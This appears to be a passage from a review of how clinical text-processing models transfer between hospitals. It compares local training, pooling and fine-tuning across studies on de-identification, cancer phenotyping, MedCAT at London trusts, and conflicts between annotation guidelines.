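A more serious problem is that the Florida notes came from only 97 patients. Yang and colleagues sampled the notes by type and apparently didn't keep each patient's notes together. If so, many names in the test notes had already appeared in the Florida training notes, which would favour the three models trained on those notes. The gap between Boston-only and local training may therefore be smaller than it looks. The comparison between pooling and fine-tuning is more reliable, because both used the same Florida notes.

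In both studies, having any local notes mattered far more than the choice between pooling and fine-tuning. A hospital that has outside data can reasonably choose whichever method is easier to run.

### How much labelling do outside notes save?

The stronger reason to obtain another hospital's notes is that they let a hospital label fewer of its own. A gain of less than one point would hardly justify the trouble. In Lee, Dobbins and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch needed about 300 local notes to reach an F1 of 90, while one that also learned from outside notes needed between 50 and 150, at most half as many.

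Hartman and colleagues studied the same trade-off but counted labelled names instead of notes. They started with the 2014 corpus and added increasing numbers of names from a target dataset. They compared fine-tuning, training on an even mixture of the two datasets, and training on the target's names alone. The mixture did about as well as fine-tuning.

On MIMIC discharge summaries, fine-tuning the outside model on about 80 labelled names beat using it unchanged. Beyond about 500 names, training only on the target's own data did as well as fine-tuning, and beyond about 1,000, further labelling improved results little. Fine-tuning beat the unchanged model with about 20 names on radiology reports and about 100 on a set of nursing notes.

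These counts are a misleading measure of the labeling work, because names are much more common in some documents than in others. The dataset's totals imply about nine names per discharge summary, but fewer than one for every two radiology reports and about one for every four nursing notes. Collecting 80 names would therefore require about nine discharge summaries, 20 names about 50 radiology reports, and 100 names about 400 nursing notes. The 400 nursing notes would probably take longer to label than the nine discharge summaries, even though each summary takes longer than each note.

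Sometimes a hospital can improve a model's results by reviewing its errors, without labeling any new notes. When Hartman and colleagues moved a model from MIMIC's discharge summaries to its radiology reports, recall was 65.7%. Of the 597 identifiers the model missed, 577 were the seven-digit record number at the top of each report. Adding a simple rule to remove that number raised recall to 99.4%.

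Rules can also supply the training labels. *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling* used 51 hand-written rules to label notes for training. On radiology notes, a Korean language model's recall rose from 0.43 without this training to 0.92 with it. But a model trained this way may also learn the rules' mistakes.

### Breast cancer notes from Minnesota to Mayo

De-identification is an unusual task, since names and dates have little to do with medicine. In *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models on a more clinical task, marking eight characteristics of breast cancers, such as size, stage and hormone receptor status, in notes and pathology reports. They developed the models at the University of Minnesota and moved them to the Mayo Clinic, where annotators followed the same guideline.

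| Model | Moved unchanged | Fine-tuned at Mayo |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field (an older statistical method) | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.785 | 0.893 |
| BERT-large (a general language model) | 0.843 | 0.905 |
| CancerBERT (a language model adapted to cancer notes) | 0.864 | 0.925 |

A version of CancerBERT built entirely at Mayo averaged an F1 score of 0.932 for exact matches over ten runs. This was only 0.007 higher than the fine-tuned version's average, but the difference was statistically significant.

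Zhou and colleagues conclude that a hospital can adopt another's model using very few resources. The fine-tuned model did skip a preliminary stage of training on about five million unlabelled Mayo documents, but it learned from the same roughly 100 labelled Mayo documents as the Mayo model, so it saved no labels. The team didn't train a general model on Mayo's labels alone, so we can't tell what Minnesota's labels contributed. They also didn't test a pooled model.

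Fine-tuning didn't improve every item. For tumour location, CancerBERT's F1 fell from 0.709 to 0.601 on exact matches but rose from 0.759 to 0.786 when partial matches counted. The fine-tuned model apparently found more of the locations, but the phrases it marked began or ended in different places from the annotators' more often. A single annotator labelled most of the Mayo documents, and inconsistent boundaries in those labels might be the cause.

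The older models relied heavily on having seen the exact terms before. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the marked terms in Minnesota's test notes with ones that appeared only in Mayo's, CancerBERT's F1 was 0.616, compared with 0.354 for the conditional random field and 0.210 for the recurrent network. No real move between hospitals would change the terms this much. The marked terms at the two institutions had an average similarity of 0.91 on the cosine measure that Chen and colleagues applied to self-harm notes, although the notes as a whole scored only 0.54. The similarity of the terms helps to explain why even the older models worked fairly well at Mayo unchanged.

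### MedCAT at three London trusts

In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) transferred a system between three London NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The trusts were King's College Hospital, University College London Hospitals, and South London and Maudsley, which provides mental health care.

MedCAT, the Medical Concept Annotation Toolkit, finds terms from a large medical dictionary in clinical notes. Some terms are ambiguous, such as "hr", which can mean "hour" or "heart rate". MedCAT resolves them by comparing the surrounding words with the contexts in which each concept's unambiguous names have appeared. It can learn those contexts from unlabelled notes, and clinicians then improve it by correcting its output.

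At King's, the team measured F1 on 14 groups of conditions and symptoms, such as diabetes and chest pain. The dictionary alone scored 0.638. Training on unlabelled MIMIC notes from Boston raised this to 0.840, adding King's own unlabelled records raised it to 0.889, and adding clinicians' labels raised it to 0.947. The Boston notes gave the largest improvement, although whichever text was added first would probably have helped the most.

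The team then passed the finished King's model to the other two trusts:

| Stage | UCLH | South London and Maudsley |
|---|---|---|
| King's model, unchanged | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| After training on local unlabelled notes | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| After training on local labels | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| Local labelled examples | 499 | 1,425 |

Unlabelled local notes made almost no difference to the average at UCLH, a general hospital trust like King's, but they helped at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust where the records are very different. The two trusts' final scores can't be compared fairly, because at South London and Maudsley the researchers discarded examples on which the annotators disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest. At UCLH, an experienced clinician settled the disagreements and the examples stayed in.

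None of these scores comes from a model trained on one trust's notes alone and tested there, except at King's. The team did make that comparison for a separate part of the system, which decides whether a mention such as "diabetes" means that the patient actually has the condition. They tested it on notes from South London and Maudsley:

| Training labels | Number of labels | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
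|---|---|---|---|
| King's only | 37,310 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| South London and Maudsley only | 1,152 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Both | 38,462 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Macro F1 weights all categories equally, while weighted F1 favors common ones. King's labels were therefore better for the common categories, and the local labels were better for the rare ones. Using both raised macro F1 by 0.08 over local training alone, many times the gain in Seattle or Florida. One likely reason is that King's supplied 32 times as many labels as the local trust. According to the text, the team trained on King's labels first and then fine-tuned on local ones, so this result also supports fine-tuning rather than pooling.

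Some of the same researchers later built a de-identification system, AnonCAT, on top of MedCAT. Kraljevic, Shek and colleagues (2023), in *Validating transformers for redaction of text from electronic health records*, trained it on documents from King's and moved it to Guy's and St Thomas', another London trust. Its recall there varied widely between types of identifier:

| Identifier | King's model, unchanged | After local fine-tuning |
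|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NHS number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Date of birth | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Telephone number | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Initials | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Hospital number | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Postcodes and NHS numbers have the same format throughout the country, and the model found all of them without any local training. Hospital numbers follow each trust's own format, and the model missed nearly half of them. However many other hospitals' notes are used for training, they may not include a new hospital's format, but its staff could describe it in a sentence.

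The researchers conclude that 150 to 300 local documents are enough for fine-tuning, but their evidence for the lower end is thin. At Guy's and St Thomas', they fine-tuned on about 260 documents and tested on about 66. At UCLH, they fine-tuned on only about 112 and tested on 28. Recall for names at UCLH was 0.96, but precision was 0.70.

### When there are plenty of labels

Cancer registries have far more labelled text than most hospitals. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning NLP Models for Cancer Registries* used 410,064 pathology reports from two registries to extract six characteristics, including a tumour's site and grade. Passing a model from one registry to the other gave an average F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.827 for pooling all the reports, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods did significantly better than training on one registry alone, so outside data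 can still help a registry that has a great deal of its own. This may be because extracting a tumour's exact type involves many rare categories.

A Canadian study had a simpler task and found no such benefit. In *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on 31,694 reports from Newfoundland and Labrador to identify reports of cancer for the province's registry. One was GatorTron, a general clinical model, and the other was BCCRTron, a version of GatorTron that had already been trained further on about 1.1 million reports from British Columbia. Of roughly 4,400 reports of cancer in the test set, GatorTron missed 48 and BCCRTron missed 54, though BCCRTron raised fewer false alarms.

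Simkin and colleagues gave the two models different sections of each report so that they would make different mistakes. BCCRTron was given mainly the checklist section, and GatorTron mainly the written diagnosis. Because the inputs differed, the results don't show that the British Columbia reports were useless. When the team flagged every report that either model had flagged, they missed only 24 cancers, though precision was slightly lower. Combining the outputs of two models therefore did more for recall than the extra training on another province's reports.

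*Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) also found little or no benefit from outside data once local data were plentiful. The researchers converted hospital records into text, trained models at one or more institutions, and fine-tuned them on either 10% or all of the target institution's training data. Models fine-tuned on all of that data came close to the scores of models trained only at the target.

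Training only on outside data can work better than training only on local data if the outside dataset is much larger. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will return to hospital. The researchers fine-tuned each model on either MIMIC's notes from Boston or a larger set from New York University's hospitals, then tested both versions on MIMIC. The Boston notes were better by 1.2 points of area under the curve for a model that had already learned from clinical text, but the New York notes were better by 2.5 points for a general-purpose model of about the same size. The researchers think the general-purpose model did better with the New York notes because they had more labelled examples, and a model with no clinical background gains more from quantity than from a close match to the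 test data.

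## Is it the number of hospitals or the variety of notes that matters?

Training on New York's notes may have worked better for Boston than training on Boston's own because there were more New York notes. The same explanation could apply to many multi-site results. A team that adds a hospital to its training data usually adds notes, and often new note types or specialties as well, so any of these could explain a higher score.

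Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, used structured data to predict whether severely ill patients would survive a slow form of dialysis. A model trained on patients from UCLA, a Los Angeles hospital system, had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.835 on UCLA patients and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, another hospital in the city. A model trained on patients from both scored 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai. But its training set was also more than twice as large (2,999 cases instead of 1,268), so the gain could come from more data, from a second hospital or from data from the hospital where it was tested.

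### Five ways to spend a labelling budget

Suppose a team can label 1,000 notes and wants a system that works at hospital F, which has supplied none. Hospitals A to E are willing to supply notes.

| Training set | Hospitals | Note types | Total notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | Discharge summaries | 200 |
| Large | A | Discharge summaries | 1,000 |
| Many hospitals | A to E, 200 notes each | Discharge summaries | 1,000 |
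| Many note types | A | Five types, 200 notes each | 1,000 |
| Both | A to E, 200 notes each | Five types, 40 of each per hospital | 1,000 |

Comparing "small" with "large" shows the effect of the number of notes. Comparing "large" with "many hospitals" shows the effect of the number of sites, and comparing "large" with "many note types" shows the effect of the variety of notes within a site. Studies that add notes from partner hospitals compare "small" with "many hospitals", which changes both the number of notes and the number of sites.

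The team should also repeat the "large" experiment with B, C, D and E in place of A, in case A's notes are unusual. The test notes have to be the types that F will use. If they are all discharge summaries, the "many note types" set contains only 200 relevant examples and will probably seem less useful than it is. The "large" set contains no nursing notes, which matters if F wants to process those too.

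### One, two or three specialties at one hospital

In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) kept the amount of training data roughly constant and varied the specialties. All their text came from a single site, through the MIMIC-III database. They collected 2,955 sentences that named a disease from oncology, cardiology or pulmonology (lung medicine). An annotator marked whether the patient had the disease, with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Each sentence was classified by the disease's specialty rather than the writer's, so a nurse's sentence about pneumonia counted as pulmonology.

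The team built seven training sets: one for each specialty, one for each pair and one for all three. Each contained between 631 and 783 sentences. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, on each training set, and tested every model on seven test sets with the same combinations of specialties.

Models trained on one specialty had an average AUC of 0.92 on test sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that included it among others, and 0.83 on test sets that left it out. On every test set, average scores rose with the number of training specialties. That result partly reflects familiarity, because a model trained on all three specialties has always seen the one in the test. The published scores allow a stricter comparison. These are averages over the three labels:

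| Test sentences | Trained on the same specialty | Trained on the better of the other two | Trained on both of the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 0.969 | 0.762 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
| Cardiology | 0.880 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.909 |
| Pulmonology | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.948 |

On an unseen specialty, models trained on two other specialties scored 0.01 to 0.02 better than models trained on only the better of those two. The training sets were about the same size, so the gain is almost entirely due to variety. It is small, and the single-specialty test sets had only 271 to 337 sentences, but it appeared in all three comparisons.

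The model trained on all three specialties had only about a third as many sentences from each as the specialised models had, but it matched the specialised model in oncology and beat the other two. Its scores may be too high, though. Khambete and colleagues describe splitting each of the seven combinations into training and test sentences. If they made those splits separately, some of the three-specialty model's training sentences may also be in the single-specialty test sets. This problem can't affect results on unseen specialties.

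Oncology was much harder for models that had not trained on it, but specialty may not be the main reason. Discharge summaries supplied 68% of the oncology sentences and all of those in the oncology test set, but only 3% to 4% of the cardiology and pulmonology sentences. Moving from those specialties to oncology therefore also changed the type of note. When the team mapped notes by their content, they grouped mainly by type.

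Other studies suggest that this kind of variety matters. Xie and colleagues found that the epilepsy models they tested lost more accuracy between departments than between institutions. In Lee, Dobbins and colleagues' de-identification experiments, the corpus that mixed note types transferred better. A team with access to only one hospital can get this variety without a data-sharing agreement by labeling notes from several departments.

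### Does distance between datasets predict the loss?

Khambete and colleagues also tried to predict how well a model would do on new text before anyone had labelled it. They used SciBERT to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. They then calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every training sentence and every test sentence, and took the median as the distance between the two sets. This distance averaged 0.230 when the specialties were the same, 0.237 when they partly overlapped and 0.245 when they were different.

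Across the 49 combinations of training and test sets, distance explained 35% of the variation in AUC for the "Yes" label, 30% for "No" and 0.3% for "Maybe". In the fitted lines, AUC falls by about 0.08 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "No" as distance increases from 0.230 to 0.245. These relationships are less certain than the very small p-values suggest, because the 49 results come from only seven models and from test sets that share specialties.

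The measure would have misled a team choosing outside training data for cardiology. The pulmonology training sentences were about as close to the cardiology test sentences (0.240) as the cardiology training sentences were (0.241), while the oncology sentences were farther away (0.249). Yet the oncology model scored 0.894 on cardiology and the pulmonology model only 0.843.

A distance based on text also can't detect concept shift. It is probably most useful as a low-effort warning. A large distance is a reason to label some local notes before relying on a model, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the model will work.

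### Text models from many institutions

*Generalizable and automated classification of TNM stage from pathology reports* (Kefeli, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2024) probably has the most varied training corpus in this literature. The corpus contains 9,523 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of cancer data from more than 500 sites, which supplied fewer than 20 reports each on average. The team trained three models, which classify the size of the tumour, its spread to nearby lymph nodes and its spread to distant organs.

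Without local training, the models had AUCs of 0.815 to 0.942 on reports from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 on held-out TCGA reports. They seem to have transferred with no loss, but there was no single-site control, so we don't know whether a model trained on the same number of reports from one hospital would have done as well.

Columbia's reports also seem to have been easier in one respect. Among the reports used for lymph nodes, 66.5% of those in TCGA did not state the stage explicitly, compared with 20.3% at Columbia. For tumour size, the figures were 35.8% and 15.3%. The easier reports could hide a real loss from changing hospitals. *Digital Registrar* (2026) also points out that the TCGA text came from scanned documents and still contains some conversion errors.

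The choice of model also had a large effect. Kefeli and colleagues compared their final lymph node model, which could process long reports, with one limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). About two-thirds of TCGA reports are longer than that. Both models were trained on TCGA reports, but at Columbia the long-input model scored 0.912 and the other 0.779. Varied training data was evidently not enough to make a model work well at a new hospital if it could process only the beginning of a report.

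In radiology, *Comparative effectiveness of convolutional neural network CNN and recurrent neural network RNN* used more than 7,370 chest scan reports from four centres to find pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The neural networks were trained on one institution's reports and outperformed a rule-based system on test sets from several institutions. This is encouraging for single-site training, but the study didn't include a network trained on several centres' reports, so it doesn't show what training on more sites would add.

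Santus and colleagues varied the number of hospitals and found that adding the second eliminated far more errors than adding the next two together. Khambete and colleagues, however, report that they tested combining datasets from only one pair of hospitals. A different pair might have given a larger or smaller gain.

The COVID-19 study by Liu and colleagues had a single-site control, and the few notes added from Kentucky and Minnesota hardly changed the amount of training data. Extra volume therefore can't easily explain BERT's gains at those two hospitals. Since both hospitals had supplied training notes, BERT more likely benefited from learning the features of their notes than from variety in general.

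### The same budget at one hospital or two

Researchers have tested the effect of the number of sites more systematically with structured hospital data, such as laboratory results and vital signs. This evidence is indirect, and as with the coded records, the effects on notes could be larger.

In *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023) made almost exactly this comparison between a large dataset and one drawn from many hospitals. They predicted whether an emergency patient's blood culture would be positive, meaning it would grow bacteria. They trained one model on 6,000 patients from VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, and others on 3,000 patients from that hospital and 3,000 from a second. They then tested the models at a third hospital.

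| Second hospital in the mixed set | Tested at | AUC, one hospital | AUC, two hospitals | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaans Medical Center, Netherlands | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 0.739 | 0.756 | 0.017 (0.011 to 0.024) |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Zaans Medical Center, Netherlands | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.010 (−0.002 to 0.023) |

The gains are close to those Khambete and colleagues got from adding a second specialty, although the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. Neither gain came from using more training data. But Schinkel and colleagues didn't report a model trained only on the second hospital's patients, so that hospital may have been a better source than the first. Boston had 27,706 patients, so the team could at least have trained a Boston-only model on 6,000 of them and tested it at Zaans.

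### More sources, but no better than the best one

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, did include models trained on each source alone. They used 334,812 intensive care stays from one Dutch database, one Swiss database and two American ones, MIMIC-IV and eICU. eICU covers 208 hospitals. The models predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

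Moving a model to another database sometimes lowered its AUC by about 0.2. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best of the three single-database models, though there were exceptions for kidney injury. The pooled models didn't generally beat the best single source, even though they had more data as well as more sources. As in the de-identification experiments, pooling seems to have helped mainly by protecting against a bad choice of source.

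Training on three sources was not always enough. On the Swiss data, the pooled model for kidney injury scored 0.683, compared with 0.826 for a model trained on Swiss patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to find patterns that hold across hospitals, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. One raised the Swiss score to 0.754, but on the other three databases it did considerably worse than ordinary training.

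With many more hospitals, the problem may largely disappear. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a single model trained across eICU's hospitals transferred well to others in the database, even compared with a model retrained on local data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because, among so many hospitals, at least one in the training data is nearly always similar to the test hospital. All of eICU's hospitals are American, though, so this doesn't show that a model trained on them would work as well in Switzerland.

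### Why the second hospital helps more than the tenth

That explanation also predicts diminishing returns. Suppose that a share *p* of hospitals write notes enough like the target's to be useful, and that a team picks *k* hospitals at random. The chance of including at least one useful hospital is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.7, the chance is 70% with one hospital, 91% with two and 99% with four. The second hospital adds 21 percentage points, and the next two together add only eight. If *p* is 0.3, the figures are 30%, 51% and 76%, so the third and fourth hospitals together add 25 points. Real hospitals aren't simply useful or useless, but the calculation suggests why breast pathology reports, which are fairly standardised, might need fewer hospitals than social histories.

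It also shows why the number of hospitals can be misleading. Ten hospitals with the same templates may provide little more variety than one, as EchoExtractor's failures outside the Department of Veterans Affairs suggest. More variety does not always help, either. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2026), a study of electrical recordings of the heart, found that combining several groups of patients in the first stage of training improved performance on similar patients but reduced it on different ones.

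### Similar hospitals or different ones?

Khambete and colleagues suggest using distance to find the new data that will add the most variety. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) recommend nearly the opposite, adding the hospitals most similar to the target. Their evidence is again indirect, because they predicted deaths in intensive care from structured data rather than notes, using 12 eICU hospitals with 1,500 training stays each.

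To compare two hospitals, the team trained a simple classifier to tell their records apart. The classifier estimates the probability *s*(*x*) that record *x* came from the candidate hospital rather than the target, and the score is the average of *s*(*x*) over the candidate's records. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals' records look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

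At one hospital, a model trained on local data alone had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding a mixture from the other hospitals left it at 0.842, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. All three additions were the same size, so volume can't explain the differences between them. Chance might explain some of the differences, because each test set had only 400 stays. Most of the hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, which works out to 20 to 40 deaths per test set.

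Across all pairs of hospitals, the score correlated weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUC when a model moved from one hospital to another, and explained about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with that change. The score worked equally well without the outcomes, so a hospital could calculate it before labelling anything.

The two recommendations suit different situations. Shen and colleagues knew the target and already had its data, so similar hospitals gave them more of what they needed. A team that doesn't yet know which hospitals will use its system has no target to match, so it needs varied sources to reduce the risk of relying on one unusual hospital. With 1,000 notes to label, that team would probably do better to take 200 from each of five hospitals than all 1,000 from one. Taking 50 from each of 20 might help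 a little more, but it would require 15 more data agreements, and the breast pathology results suggest the extra benefit could be very small.

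## When does adding another hospital's data make a system worse?

Taking 200 notes from each of five hospitals is a good plan only if a label means the same thing at all five. If annotators at two hospitals follow different rules, adding the second hospital's notes trains the model to label in ways that count as errors at the first. Even when every label is correct, extra data can do harm if one hospital's notes contain far more positive cases than another's, because a model can learn to identify which hospital a note came from and use that to predict the label.

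Either problem can outweigh the benefit of having more notes. The two need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse.

### Pooling Mayo's labels with a competition's

Wagholikar, Torii and colleagues (2013), in *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction*, combined two corpora in which annotators had marked medical problems (diseases and symptoms). One contained 160 notes from the Mayo Clinic. The other contained 349 reports from two Boston institutions and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, used in a 2010 competition run by the American research centre i2b2. The i2b2 corpus had 11,967 marked problems, nearly six times Mayo's 2,076.

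The team used a tagger, a program that marks phrases. It looks up words in a medical dictionary, identifies their parts of speech, and passes the results to a conditional random field, the older statistical method that Zhou and colleagues also moved from Minnesota to Mayo. These are its F1 scores, counting a phrase as correct only if it began and ended exactly where the annotators' phrase did. The pooled scores are calculated from the losses the team reports.

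| Training labels | F1 on Mayo notes | F1 on i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus only | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Other corpus only | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Both, pooled | 0.46 | 0.75 |

For the first and last rows, the team divided the test corpus into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The pooled tagger therefore trained on the same local notes as the local tagger, plus the whole of the other corpus. Adding the other corpus lowered F1 by 12 points on Mayo's notes and by 4 points on i2b2's.

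Pooling hurt results on Mayo's notes more, probably because Mayo's corpus was so much smaller. i2b2 supplied nearly nine in ten of the marked problems in the pooled training set for the Mayo tests, while Mayo supplied fewer than one in five in the set for the i2b2 tests. The tagger for Mayo's notes therefore learned mostly from examples marked by people who weren't following Mayo's rules.

### "A fever" or "fever"

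Much of Mayo's loss came from disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends. When the team accepted any overlap between the tagger's phrase and the annotators', the local tagger's F1 on Mayo's notes was 0.82, and pooling lowered it by only 3 points instead of 12. The pooled tagger still found most of the same problems but marked slightly different stretches of text.

Differences between the two annotation guidelines made this likely. The i2b2 annotators included articles, as in "a fever" and "the cough", while Mayo's annotators marked only "fever" and "cough". About 11% of the i2b2 phrases began with an article or a similar word, such as "any" or "some", and another 3% began with "his" or "her".

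Exact matching counts an extra word as two errors. If the correct answer is "fever" and a tagger marks "a fever", the tagger is scored as making one wrong finding and missing one correct finding. Suppose a tagger finds all 100 problems in a set of Mayo notes but includes an extra "a" or "the" in 20 of them. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, although a doctor reading the output would see nothing wrong with it.

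Other differences affected what counted as a problem. Mayo's annotators marked "cancer" in "cancer department", whereas i2b2's ignored anything that wasn't about the patient. The i2b2 guideline included viruses and bacteria, which Mayo's excluded. The i2b2 guideline also had rules for longer phrases. "Pain in chest" was one phrase because it could be rearranged as "chest pain", while "diarrhea, nausea and vomiting" was three. Mayo's guideline didn't cover such cases explicitly, so its annotators may have settled them one at a time.

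Mayo's annotators also linked every phrase to an entry in a large medical vocabulary, while i2b2's could mark problems that the vocabulary lacked. Wagholikar and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the tagger trained on Mayo's labels lost more performance on i2b2's notes than the i2b2 tagger lost on Mayo's. A tagger that has learned to skip problems outside the vocabulary will miss them in a corpus where annotators labeled them.

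Statistically, all of this is concept shift, since the same words have different labels in the two corpora. But the difference comes from the annotation guidelines, not from the clinicians or their patients, so a team can remove some of it by editing the labels. That wouldn't work if the words meant different things at the two hospitals.

### Removing the articles

Correcting every difference would have taken a lot of manual work, so the team corrected only those a program could handle. It removed articles and possessives from the start of the i2b2 labels, which changed 15% of them, and left the notes unchanged. Pooling then lowered Mayo's F1 by 6 points instead of 12 on exact matches, and by 2 points instead of 3 when partial matches counted.

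The edit raised the share of Mayo's marked phrases that also appeared among i2b2's only from 42.9% to 43.7%, so the tagger's improvement on Mayo's notes probably did not come from seeing more of Mayo's phrases in training. More likely, training on the original labels had made the tagger start phrases at the article as a general rule, and training on the edited labels did not.

Possible causes of the other 6 points include the harder differences between the guidelines, which remained, and the different kinds of documents in the two corpora. The i2b2 reports were discharge summaries and progress notes, while Mayo's notes were a random selection from its record system. Neither corpus recorded the type of each document, so the team couldn't match them by type. The team also didn't try giving Mayo's notes more weight in training, although it proposed weighting some of the tagger's inputs in future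 work. Matching the documents or giving Mayo's notes more weight might have reduced the loss further.

Wagholikar and colleagues describe an earlier case of the same problem in biology, where researchers pooled three collections of articles with labelled protein names. Performance dropped by 12%, and the pooled corpus became useful only after the researchers removed the incompatibilities between the labels.

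### Small corpora can still gain

Even mismatched labels can help a hospital that has very few of its own. When Wagholikar and colleagues trained on parts of the Mayo corpus, adding the i2b2 reports always lowered precision but nearly always raised recall, presumably because the reports contained kinds of phrases that a small set of Mayo notes lacked. F1 rose when there were few Mayo notes, because the gain in recall was larger than the loss of precision, and fell when there were more. With the articles removed, pooling kept helping up to a larger number of Mayo notes.

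The full Mayo corpus, with only 160 notes, was already past that number. This doesn't make 160 notes a general threshold, though. The team points out that its result is a single observation, and the threshold must depend on how badly the guidelines conflict and how many outside notes there are.

A hospital that has already labelled some notes can find its own threshold with little extra work. It can set some of those notes aside for testing, train with and without the outside corpus, and repeat the comparison as its annotators finish more notes. Once the outside corpus stops helping, the hospital can drop it or use it only for a first stage of training before fine-tuning on local labels. Wagholikar and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, but with Mayo's notes it would at least mean that the last stage of training followed Mayo's own annotation rules.

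### The same reports under one guideline

Two years earlier, three of the same researchers, Torii, Wagholikar and Liu, had found that pooling helped. In *Using machine learning for concept extraction on clinical documents* (2011), they divided the i2b2 corpus into four sets: discharge summaries from each of the three institutions, and progress notes from Pittsburgh. Annotators had marked problems, tests and treatments in all four sets under one guideline. The researchers trained taggers on all 15 combinations of the sets and tested each tagger on every set.

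Adding a second training set usually raised F1 substantially more than adding a third or fourth, which helped little. For example, a tagger trained on Pittsburgh's progress notes and one Boston institution's summaries scored 0.882 on problems in the Pittsburgh notes. Adding the other Boston institution's summaries raised this to 0.888, and using all four sets raised it to 0.890. When a larger combination did worse, the difference was tiny. On one Boston set, F1 fell from 0.787 with three training sets to 0.785 with four.

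So pooling helped when every set followed one guideline and hurt when Mayo's labels followed another. But the pooled sets also differed in size and variety. The four i2b2 sets had 73 to 98 documents each, and three of them contained the same type of document. Mayo's notes were more varied, and the corpus pooled with them was far larger.

The amount of training data may also explain much of the 2011 gain. As Torii and colleagues increased their training data from 50% to 90% of the whole i2b2 corpus, most scores kept rising steadily, so more notes from a single institution might have helped as much as notes from a second one.

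The repair experiment is better evidence that labels matter, because it changed only the labels on the same notes. A more complete test would relabel Mayo's 160 notes under the i2b2 guideline and pool the corpora again. If pooling then helped, the difference in guidelines would explain the original loss. If it still hurt, the cause would have to be the documents or the way each hospital writes.

For new corpora, Wagholikar and colleagues recommend a shared guideline and two rounds of annotation. Annotators would first mark every phrase that expresses a problem, whether or not a standard vocabulary includes it, and then link the phrases to vocabulary entries. Another team could then filter the labels to suit its own definition, which is much easier than adding missing labels. They also want annotators to record each document's type. Even a shared guideline isn't enough if annotators struggle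 to apply it to unfamiliar notes, as the low agreement on Kentucky's COVID-19 notes suggests.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the drug use

Even when labels are consistent, pooling data can hurt performance if the hospitals differ in how often each label occurs. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* examines this with SHAC, the corpus of social histories from MIMIC and the University of Washington (UW). The task was to decide whether a note described drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1% of the UW notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes.

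Most of that gap came from the program that selected UW's training notes, not from the patients. A model can't distinguish the two causes, because its training data shows only that UW notes are twice as likely to be positive.

The text also identifies which notes come from Seattle. UW's notes contain blank forms, the heading "toxic habits" and the names of local shelters. None of these is evidence that a patient uses drugs, but each shows that a note is probably from UW, which makes it a clue to the label in the pooled data. Confounding by provenance occurs only when the hospital affects the wording of the notes and label rates differ between hospitals.

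How far could a model get by recognising the hospital and nothing else? Suppose it gives every UW note a higher score than every MIMIC note, and the test set contains 1,000 notes from each. At the rates in the corpus, 411 of the 609 positive notes come from UW, or 67.5%, and so do 589 of the 1,391 negative notes, or 42.3%. If we count ties as half, the chance that a random positive note outranks a random negative one is

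AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.675 − 0.423) ≈ 0.63

The same model does much worse if the rates change:

| Share of notes with drug abuse | AUC of a model that only recognises the hospital |
|---|---|
| UW 41.1%, MIMIC 19.8% (as in training) | 0.63 |
| Equal at both hospitals | 0.50 |
| UW 19.8%, MIMIC 41.1% | 0.37 |

A real model would also learn words such as "cocaine", so the hospital would influence its scores much less. But any use it made of the shortcut would still improve its results in ordinary testing. If a team sets aside a random fifth of its pooled notes for testing, those notes have the same label rates as the training notes, so recognising the hospital helps on both.

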